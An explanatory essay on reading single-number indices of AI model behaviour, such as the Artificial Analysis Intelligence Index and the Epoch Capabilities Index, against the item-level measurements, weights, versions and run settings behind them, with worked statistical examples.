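# How to read a single-number index of AI model behaviour alongside the measurements behind it

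## What an index keeps and what it discards

An index of AI model behaviour is a single number calculated by a fixed rule from many measurements of what a model does. Examples include the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly and a composite score that combines dozens of tests. Companies publish these numbers when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to compare models.

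Every index is based on an instrument, which consists of the questions or tasks (each one an item), the wording of the prompts, the settings under which the model runs, the rule that scores its outputs, and the item-by-item records that result. A score of 95%, even if calculated correctly, doesn't show whether the model fails at random or always on the same tasks, or whether a failure wastes a minute of someone's time or destroys their database.

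### A small test

A language model draws each piece of its answer from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat a single answer as one draw from a response distribution, which gives the probability of each possible outcome of a model under stated conditions. They estimate this distribution by running the same prompt many times, using a fresh session for each run. If outcome *i* occurs *n* times in *N* runs, its estimated probability is *n*/*N*.

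In one of their tests, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify the risk of a borrower with an annual income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt stated that debt payments below 30% of income mean low risk, between 30% and 50% medium, and above 50% high. The ratio is 40%, so the right answer is "medium". They used five wordings and three temperatures (temperature is a setting that controls how freely the model departs from its most probable continuation), and ran each combination 100 times. The wrong answer they observed was "high", and its frequency depended strongly on the wording. Asking the model to review the ratio before answering did not eliminate the error and sometimes made performance worse.

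Averaging the share of correct answers over the five wordings would give an index of this behaviour. The index would be a point estimate, a single value given without its uncertainty or the spread across the wordings.

Some information is lost before anyone takes an average. One of the five wordings asked for the classification first and an explanation on the next line. Some replies opened with "high risk", worked through the arithmetic, and then corrected themselves to "medium". A scorer who reads only the first line records errors, while one who reads the whole reply records 100% correct answers from the same text. Garcia-Lorite and Merino therefore count the mapping from text to outcome as part of the measurement, to be validated like any other part.

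Many instruments leave that mapping to a judge, a model or classifier that scores another model's outputs. A judge also has a distribution, over possible scores, and the usual practice is to keep only the most likely one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *TrustJudge* that this step can erase real differences. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale gives one answer a 90% probability of scoring 4 and a 10% probability of scoring 5, and gives another answer 60% and 40%. The most likely score is 4 for both answers, but the expected scores, which TrustJudge uses instead, are 4.1 and 4.4.

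With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, the change reduced the share of answer pairs whose scores conflicted with a head-to-head comparison from 23.32% to 14.89%. But the proof covers only pairs built like the one above, and the expected score is still one number. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and a judge that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both produce 4.0, although only the split is a reason to check the answer again.

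### Four kinds of variation

The borrower test varied the runs and the wording, but it contained only one item and turned up only one kind of mistake, so it could not show how performance differs between kinds of task or how mistakes differ in severity. Most indices of model behaviour combine several of these kinds of variation.

A model's outputs can differ even when the prompt stays the same. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in outputs to rerunning the same model on the same prompt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model offered the setting, and still found low consistency in whether an agent succeeded. (An agent here is a model that takes actions through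 tools, such as editing files or booking flights.) They illustrate this with an airline's service agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies the same refund on two. Rounding in the arithmetic and changing server loads are enough to make identical requests produce different outputs.

None of this is visible in a single output. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to find rare behaviours.

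Rewording questions can change many answers without changing the average score. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions produced no detectable change in accuracy for any of them, yet 8–23% of items changed answer. Accuracy can stay the same because answers that go from right to wrong offset those that go from wrong to right, and a change from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy. According to the paper, this instability is disqualifying in a clinic, where the same case has to get the same diagnosis.

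*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates four ways to measure accuracy on a set of paraphrased questions: accuracy on the original wording, average accuracy over the paraphrases, the share of questions with at least one paraphrase answered correctly, and the share with all of them answered correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 44.8% on the original wording and averaged 43.3% over the paraphrases, but its most common answer to a question made up, on average, only 69.3% of its answers to that question. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates variation due to task difficulty from variation due to the prompt, and found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning can substantially change how models rank.

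**Kinds of task.** Differences in performance between items, kinds of task or groups of users are called heterogeneity. *GlobeBench* (2026) asks language models to predict what an action will do in a simulated environment, where some actions end in an error. Pooled over 20 models, the models passed 53.16% of the error items and 16.16% of the normal ones. The four models that did best on error items, including GPT-6 Astra, passed 83.2–93.5% of those and only 19–45% of the normal ones. The models predicted an error on just 1.21% of normal decisions, so they were not simply predicting errors everywhere. More often, they correctly predicted that the action would succeed but got the resulting state wrong.

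A count of failures discards their severity. It treats an agent that misformats a date the same as one that deletes a customer's files. Rabanser and colleagues measure severity separately, weighting low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from one. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because they consider safety violations tail events, meaning the rare or most severe outcomes at the bad end of a distribution.

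That is a sensible decision, but the safety score itself has the same problem. An agent that commits low-severity violations on 20% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does an agent that commits high-severity violations on 5% of them. The worst category also counts only four times as much as the mildest, so the score can't show that one failure did a hundred times as much harm as another.

How much each kind of variation contributes depends heavily on the instrument. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, split the uncertainty of an average score into its sources for two tests. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety test that uses judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, differences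 between questions accounted for about 80%, and all wording effects together accounted for 2.7%. These shares apply only to the average score. Wording can barely change an average and still change individual answers a good deal, as it did with the pathology systems.

### What nobody can recover from the index

An index maps a response distribution to a single number, and many different distributions map to the same number. If two distributions share an index value but differ in some other property, such as the rate of catastrophic failures, no calculation from the index alone can give the correct rate for both. A property can therefore be recovered from an index only if it is the same in every distribution that shares the index value.

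An enormous number of different distributions usually share the same index value. If a model gets 95 of 100 test items right in a single run, more than 75 million different sets of five failures could have produced that score. If each item has its own probability of success, describing the model's behaviour on the test takes 100 numbers, and fixing their average leaves 99 of them free to vary.

An average discards how failures are spread across prompts, as two invented models show. Model A has a 95% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any prompt, independently of its other attempts. Model B always succeeds on 95% of prompts and always fails on the remaining 5%. Both average 95%. If each model tries every prompt four times, A has an 81.5% chance (0.95⁴) of succeeding on all four attempts at a given prompt, and about a six-in-a-million chance (0.05⁴) of failing on all four. B succeeds on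 all four attempts for 95% of prompts and fails on all four for the other 5%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of single attempts that succeed (pass@1) | 95% | 95% |
| Prompts right on all four attempts (pass^4) | 81.5% | 95% |
| Prompts right at least once in four attempts (pass@4) | 99.9994% | 95% |
| Typical change in score when the same 100 prompts run again | about 2 points | none |
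| Prompts failed once that succeed on a second attempt | 95% | 0% |

The average does not help in choosing between A and B. Rabanser and colleagues prefer B's pattern because failures on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks allow targeted debugging, and an operator can route those tasks elsewhere, whereas random failures could land anywhere. That reasoning holds for an unattended system whose operator knows which 5% of tasks B fails, but not for a user whose work falls inside that 5% and who gains nothing by asking again. A is the better choice if someone can check the answers or take the majority of several, because the majority of three attempts is right 99.3% of the time with A and still 95% with B.

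Adding the standard deviation does not help either, which may come as a surprise. When every outcome scores 0 or 1, the average fixes the variance, at 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for both models. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this total into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs of the same question

All of the 0.0475 lies between runs for A and between questions for B. Separating the two parts requires repeated runs, with results recorded for each question.

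Real models fall between A and B, mostly nearer to B. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that lies between items, for several models on a coding test. It would be 0 for A and 1 for B, and the measured values ran from 0.59 to 0.95. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, gave each question two versions of the documents and measured how much an error on one version raised the chance of an error on the other. The ratio would be 1 for A and would have no upper limit for B. It was 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for a Gemini model, although a fresh set of documents is a somewhat larger change than a plain rerun.

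The contrast also appears between tasks with nearly the same score. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One task is solving word problems about small tables, and the other is judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each argument question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next, as B's do.

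A single number also discards information about severity. Suppose each use of model C has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1, and each use of model D has a 0.05% chance of causing a loss of 100. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's formula, expected loss is each outcome's probability times its loss, summed over all outcomes. That gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for C and 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 for D.

Over a thousand uses, C produces about 50 small losses, give or take seven. D has a 61% chance of producing no loss, and otherwise produces at least one loss of 100. An operator with reserves of 80 would almost certainly survive a thousand uses of C but would have a 39% chance of ruin with D. The standard deviation, which was useless for comparing A and B, does separate these two models, at about 0.22 per use for C and 2.24 for D. A measure aimed at the tail may still miss the difference if its threshold is badly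 placed. For example, the average loss among the worst 5% of cases (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) is 1 for both models.

### When one number is enough

A single number is enough for many decisions, because they depend only on the quantity that the index estimates. Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a month to a model and pays €2 to repair each failure, whatever its nature. At 95% success, its expected monthly repair bill is €1,000 with either A or B. A large insurer that pools millions of uses and can easily absorb a loss of 100 has little reason to distinguish C from D. Some of the researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed were content with automatic metrics for similar reasons. One used standard benchmarks while improving a model's general accuracy, where the goal was more or less an overall average. Others, who were building for a particular purpose, found that the available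 metrics did not apply to their problem.

This holds only if the inputs in use come in the same mix as the inputs in the test. If the prompts that B always fails grow from 5% of the traffic to 20%, B's success rate drops to 80%, while A's stays at 95%. In GlobeBench, the pooled success rate would be about 35% with equal numbers of error items and normal items, but about 20% with one error item in ten, with no change in any model.

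One number can also be enough if it is a sufficient statistic for the unknown quantity. This means that once we know the statistic, the rest of the data carries no further information about that quantity. More exactly, the probability of the detailed data, given the statistic, does not depend on the unknown quantity.

The standard example is a series of independent attempts with the same unknown success probability *p*. Any particular sequence with *t* successes in *n* attempts has probability *p*^*t* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *t*), so given *t*, every order is equally likely, whatever *p* is. Someone who knows *n* and *t* therefore learns nothing more about *p* from the full list of results.

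Under this statistical model, a single *p* also determines everything else about success and failure. The share of prompts right on all four attempts is *p* to the fourth power, and the many-to-one problem disappears because the assumption rules out all the other distributions. That assumption describes model A. For model B, it matters a great deal where the failures fall, and the total doesn't show this. A statistic is sufficient only under an assumed statistical model, and it stops being sufficient if that model is wrong. One simple check is to rerun the failed items. If the assumption holds, they should succeed the second time about as often as any other item.

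Even a correct assumption about success rates does not cover severity unless all failures are equally severe. The same limit applies to normally distributed data. The sample mean is a sufficient statistic for the true mean when the variance is known, but when the variance is unknown, the sample variance is needed too.

A third case is the extreme score. A model that truly succeeds 100% of the time must succeed on every item and every run, so the average determines the whole pattern of successes. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable enough model will automatically be reliable and needs no separate measurement. They accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests. The reply seems right, though the room for hidden differences in consistency shrinks as the average rises.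 At an average of 95%, the share of prompts right on all four attempts can lie anywhere between 81.5% and 95%; at 99.9%, it must lie between 99.6% and 99.9%. A high average does not limit the severity of failures in this way, since a model that fails once in a thousand uses could be making a typing error or deleting a database.

### Spread and sampling error

Careful publications put a confidence interval around the average. The interval reflects sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from estimating the average with limited data. A reader could mistake it for the spread, which is how much the model's behaviour itself varies and which would remain even with unlimited data.

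The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. With one run on each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, it is 2.2 percentage points for both A and B, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 99%. With 10,000 prompts, the interval narrows to about 94.6% to 95.4%, but it is still the same for A and B, so the larger sample makes the average more precise without showing how the two differ.

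Better statistical design can reduce the sampling error much further. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 11 points before an ordinary comparison counts as significant. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several runs of each, lowers that threshold to between two and four points. This makes it much easier to tell which model has the higher average, but readers still need the item-level records to see which items fail and how badly.

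An interval also covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. One run gives model B's exact benchmark accuracy, because a rerun would give the same score, but its accuracy on new questions remains uncertain. Model A's score would change on a rerun, so even its benchmark accuracy is uncertain. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, so an error bar needs a label identifying which kind of accuracy it applies to.

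Standard errors often leave out the uncertainty from the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included such choices. Adding items makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows while the error from using one particular judge stays the same, so the interval misses the true value more often. Messing's corrected intervals fix this, but they are still intervals around an average. The variance components he estimates along the way are more useful for understanding the shape of the behaviour, because they separate differences between items from differences between runs, and A from B.

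## Rebuilding a capability index from its parts

The first check on an index is to find its components, the weight of each, the scale that puts them into common units and the version number, and then try to reproduce the published figure. This shows which measurements affect the index most and where two models with nearly the same score differ.

Two widely used indices of capability, meaning how well models perform difficult tasks, are calculated in quite different ways. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes a weighted average of test scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, fits a statistical model to test scores and publishes each AI model's estimated ability.

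### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026. The index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth 25%. One evaluation, AA-Omniscience, supplies two components, so the average has ten terms.

| Component | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with thousands of files | 15% |
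| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex work through a computer's command line | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks through the command line | 15% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
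| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions answered correctly | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding wrong answers when the model doesn't know | 5% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions in many subjects | 10% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. The text of the announcement gives the top two models' scores on four evaluations that together make up half the index's weight, which is enough to see how the one-point lead arises.

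| | Weight | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Opus 5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 42% | +0.60 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 64% | +0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 63% | −0.60 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61% | 72% | −1.10 |
| Weighted sum | 50% | 28.65 | 29.35 | −0.70 |

GPT-6 Astra leads by 0.7 points on this half of the index. Subtracting each model's points on this half from its published total leaves about 29.4 points from the other half for Opus 5.5 and 27.7 for GPT-6 Astra. The split for GPT-6 Astra is slightly inexact because its CritPt score comes from the "high" effort setting and its total from "max". Opus 5.5 ranks first because of its scores on some mix of office work, factual knowledge and command-line tasks, so a buyer who wants a model for physics has no reason to follow the ranking.

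The same subtraction can also reveal errors. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA and 31% on GDP.pdf, all of which stayed in the index. If those scores still held in October, they add 10.9 points, bringing the model's sum to 40.2 from 70% of the weight. To reach 57, it needs another 16.8 points from AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which means averaging a plausible 56 out of 100 across the two. A required average of 110 would have meant that the weights or the version were wrong.

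Recomputing the number also requires reading the scoring rules for each evaluation, which Artificial Analysis lists on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. GDP.pdf gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, whereas AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, and zero if the model violates a guardrail. Artificial Analysis reports both versions of the AutomationBench-AA result. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.6% of workflows. The index uses the partial-credit figure with a weight of 5%, which raises GPT-6 Astra's index score by 1.3 points compared with using the full-completion figure. That difference is larger than the gap between first and second place.

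AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its score is an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means the stronger side wins about 64% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1812, which can't be averaged directly with percentages. Raschka, who recalculates category scores from the components, notes that the rating is normalised first. Anyone who rebuilds the total needs the normalisation formula, because it determines how many index points each Elo point adds.

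A one-point lead is also small compared with the sampling error. CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems, Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and FrontierCode has 132. If we treat each set as a sample from a larger population of similar tasks, the four evaluations in the second table alone give Opus 5.5's total a standard error of up to about 1.3 points. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the published totals don't allow one.

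### How weights decide the order

Suppose model A leads model B by 1 point overall. A is 10 points ahead on coding and 10 points behind on physics. Moving one percentage point of weight from coding to physics takes 0.1 from A's advantage on coding and adds 0.1 to its disadvantage on physics, so its lead falls by 0.2. Moving five percentage points produces a tie, and moving six puts B in front. In general:

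new lead = old lead − weight moved × (A's lead on the first component − A's lead on the second)

Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and trails by 11 on CritPt, a difference of 15. Moving 6.7 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would therefore cancel Opus 5.5's one-point lead on the index. FrontierCode's weight would fall from 15% to 8.3%, and CritPt's would rise from 10% to 16.7%. It's hard to see how any fact about the two models could show which pair of weights is right. Artificial Analysis rounds its totals, so the true lead could be anything from just above zero to just under two points, and the shift needed for a tie could be anything from almost nothing to 13 percentage points.

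The smallest weights deserve the closest look, because a component that barely affects the total can still matter a great deal to a user. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The index includes one minus this rate, the non-hallucination score, at a weight of 5%. A 20-point fall in that score therefore lowers the index by only one point, and a 10-point gain on HLE-Diamond offsets it.

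Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. It puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, so at about 62, while Gemini 4 Carbon has 60. When GPT-6.2 Astra fails to give a correct answer to a factual question, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. This 48-point difference reduces GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.4 index points, to about two. The two models would tie if non-hallucination had a weight of about 9% and the other weights shrank in proportion.

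A user won't always want the model with the lower hallucination rate, though, because it can still make more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is the 20 wrong answers divided by the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. A second model answers 80 correctly, gets 15 wrong, and declines 5, so its rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The rate measures only how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so a reader also needs the accuracy score to know how many wrong answers to expect.

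The choice of questions can change how much a benchmark affects an index, even if its stated weight stays the same. Artificial Analysis built the hard subset of CritPt by taking 70 questions and removing 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are 11 points apart on the remaining 40. If both can solve the 30 easy questions every time, they would score 78% and 84% on the full set, about 6 points apart. Removing the easy questions multiplies every such gap by 70/40, or 1.75, which has the same effect on the order of the models as raising CritPt's weight from 10% to 17.5%. There are still good reasons to drop questions that everyone gets right.

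Artificial Analysis publishes several indices that weight much the same material differently. Its *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives both models 53 on version 4.3.2 of the general Intelligence Index. On the company's industry indices, Fable 5.1 leads by 1 point in finance, 1 in law, 3 in strategy and operations, and 6 in healthcare. All four leave out Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which GPT-6 Astra led by 7 points, and the healthcare index adds a test of reasoning over medical records.

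### The same model under another version

A change to the index also lowered Fable 5.1's score, although the model stayed the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 66 on September 1, 2026, the highest score the company had measured, and 53 eight days later. Three other models' scores fell by similar amounts.

| | September 1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
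| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

In between, Artificial Analysis had twice replaced easier tests with harder ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on September 4, adding AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropping GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the best models had no room left to improve. Version 4.3 followed within days and added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. The company said it had held back changes to keep the index stable through recent model launches, but that frontier models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5.

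The order of the models changed along with their scores, so a reader cannot convert between versions by subtracting 13 points from every model. In under eight weeks, GPT-6 Astra went from behind Fable 5.1 on version 4.2 to level with it on version 4.3, as described in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and then ahead of it on version 5. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on version 5, and Fable 5.1 could have scored no more than 55, the score of the model in third place.

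The contents of the index explain much of this. GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, carried 20% of the weight in June, more than any other evaluation, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its weight had fallen to 10% by version 4.3, and version 5 dropped the test. GDPval-AA was one of the few tests on which GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor.

An index's component tests can change too. In October, Artificial Analysis revised the test that measures hallucination rate, removing questions that nearly every model got right, and most models' net scores fell as a result. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate in November was 59%, up from GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September, but it is unclear how much of that eight-point rise is due to the model.

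A model's score can change slightly even within one version of the index. Opus 5.5 scored 58 when version 5 launched and 59 three weeks later. Rounding could explain the change, and so could the Elo component, since ratings from head-to-head comparisons can shift when new models join. This one-point change equals the lead that had put Opus 5.5 in first place.

Run settings make a much larger difference. Most current models let the user choose an effort level, which controls how much computation goes into an answer. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, where each task costs about ten times as much ($10.04 against $0.98). A score of 58 is therefore incomplete without the effort level, and quite misleading for a company that plans to run the model at low effort. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 to follow models over time on one continuous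 scale, a sensible response to breaks between versions. Epoch originally created its index to make comparisons over time.

### A fitted ability

Benchmarks (standard tests) are useful for comparing AI models only for a short time. Weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%, so a benchmark can distinguish only the models in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale that can span years. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, using a method described in the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded and helped write.

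Nobody chooses the weights. Instead, Epoch AI assumes that every score follows one equation:

performance(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* × [*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*])

Here *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope controls how fast the score rises as ability passes that point. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in ability can take a model from answering few of them to answering nearly all. A mix of easy and hard questions makes the slope shallower.

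The fitting procedure estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. This is possible because the groups of models that took each test overlap. Suppose models P and Q both took an easy test, and models Q and R both took a hard one. Q's results show how much harder the second test is, so P and R can be placed on the same scale even though they took no test in common. Epoch's 2025 data contained 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. A complete table would have 5,733 entries, so about four-fifths of the possible results were missing, and the procedure relied on the equation in their place.

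The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI rescaled it to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 150. Because the scores are fitted jointly, adding new models or results can slightly change an old model's score even if its own data are unchanged. Reproducing an ECI value therefore requires rerunning the whole calculation with Epoch's public code and the data from the right date, whereas the Intelligence Index can be reproduced with a pocket calculator.

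A calculator is enough for the opposite operation, however, and it is the more useful one. Once a benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, the equation turns any ECI value into an expected score. Take the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics contest. A curve with difficulty 138 and slope 0.25 runs close to the results in Epoch's 2025 table. It gives these expected scores:

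| ECI | Expected score on the mock AIME |
|---|---|
| 130 | 12% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 146 | 88% |
| 154 | 98% |

The curve also shows where a benchmark helps distinguish models. Near the middle, one ECI point raises the expected mock AIME score by about six percentage points. At an expected score of 98%, it adds less than half a percentage point, a difference that a few careless errors would hide. Epoch can therefore keep old benchmarks in the index without blurring the comparison of new models.

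### Where models depart from the curve

Models with the same ECI have the same expected score, so any difference in their actual scores is information that the index leaves out. In the 2025 table, Claude Opus 4.1 (without extended thinking), o3-mini at medium effort and an April version of Gemini 2.5 Flash all have an ECI of 138.6. The curve above gives each an expected score of 54% on the mock AIME, but their actual scores were 40%, 64% and 73%, respectively.

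Solving the equation for ability converts these scores to the ECI scale. The curve predicts a score of 73% at an ECI of 142 and 40% at an ECI of about 136, so the two models are about six points apart on this kind of mathematics. When Opus 4.1 was run with a budget for extended thinking, its ECI was only two points higher, but it scored 69%.

Older and smaller models depart even further from the curve. Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both have an ECI of about 104, but on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Falcon scored 25% and the much smaller Qwen model scored 66%. Epoch warns that highly specialised models can have low ECI values even when they are strong in their own area. It also warns that developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) may do so more aggressively. Either specialisation or tuning could explain a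 departure from the curve, but they have opposite implications for someone deciding whether to use the model.

Epoch applies the same backward step to whole groups of benchmarks and publishes the results as ECI values for particular domains. A model with a mathematics value of 160 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it had a general ECI of 166, a mathematics value of 170 and a software engineering value of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points lower in general ECI, at 164, but three points higher in software engineering, at 167. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index.

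Some differences between an index and its components are hard to explain even when the component scores are available. GPT-5 at high effort scored higher than GPT-5 at medium effort on the mock AIME (91% against 87%) and on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test (27% against 25%), but its ECI was slightly lower (149.6 against 150.0). Results on other benchmarks must have pulled it down, or the medium setting may have been tested on a different set of benchmarks.

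### The case for a single ability

The best argument for reducing capability to one number is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores a century ago and called the shared quantity the general factor. Epoch itself makes the comparison with IQ tests. If one underlying ability explained nearly all the differences between models, the choice of weights would hardly matter, because every reasonable weighting would rank the models the same way.

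Epoch's table has 85 scores on the mock AIME, from 1% to 91%, which allow a rough test of the curve with difficulty 138 and slope 0.25. The curve accounts for about 93% of the variance in these scores and typically misses by seven or eight percentage points. That is impressive for a single number that summarises dozens of tests, but it slightly overstates the index's accuracy because Epoch used these same scores to estimate the models' abilities.

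But the 85 entries run from the original GPT-4 to models released two and a half years later. An index can predict scores very well across such a wide range and still do rather badly among models of similar capability, which are usually the ones buyers choose between. Among the 28 entries with an ECI between 136 and 141, the same curve leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained, and the best straight line through those points leaves a third. Some of this is sampling error, but eight entries within 0.6 points of one another on the ECI have mock AIME scores ranging from 36% to 73%.

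The misses follow a pattern that sampling error would not produce. The six largest shortfalls are all for Claude models running without a budget for extended thinking. The nine largest overshoots are all for models with "Flash", "mini" or "nano" in their names, which companies use to label smaller and cheaper versions. In 2025, small models were better at contest mathematics than their general ability suggested, and Claude models were worse unless they had a budget for extended thinking. We therefore need at least one more dimension to describe these models, even if it matters less than the first.

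The Intelligence Index shows a similar pattern for the models of October 2026. Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine evaluations, and five other models shared first place on the remaining six. If a single ability determined every score, one model would have come first on all nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46 overall, 12 points below Opus 5.5. It trailed Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond but had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

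Epoch AI concedes that describing a model's capabilities with a single number is "over-simplified", but reasonably argues that the method is inexpensive, because it reuses existing results, and produces a plausible ranking. The evidence supports using the ECI to tell one generation of models from the next, or to follow progress over several years. The evidence for using it to choose between two models that are three points apart is much weaker, and the domain values or individual benchmarks are a better guide for that choice.

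### Whether equal steps are equal gains

People who use an index to say that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down have to assume that the step from 140 to 150 is as large as the step from 150 to 160.

There is little reason to think that equal differences in a weighted average of percentages represent equal differences in capability. The same two models are 11 points apart on the hard subset of CritPt and about 6 points apart on the full set, although neither model has changed. At equal weights, going from 10% to 20% on one benchmark adds as much to the total as going from 80% to 90% on another, however difficult each gain was to achieve.

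Epoch makes a stronger claim for its own scale: the ECI is linear, so a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere. In the equation, equal ECI gains multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, where the odds are the expected score divided by one minus the expected score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.25, a gain of 8 ECI points multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. That gain raises an expected score of 12% to 50%, 50% to 88%, or 88% to 98%.

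The objection is that this equality comes from the choice of equation. If we replace every ability *C* with 2^(*C*/5) and adjust the curves to match, the new scale predicts exactly the same scores and ranks the models in the same order. But a gain that was constant on the old scale now doubles with every 5 points of *C*, so steady progress becomes exponential. We can't determine from the benchmark scores alone which scale is true.

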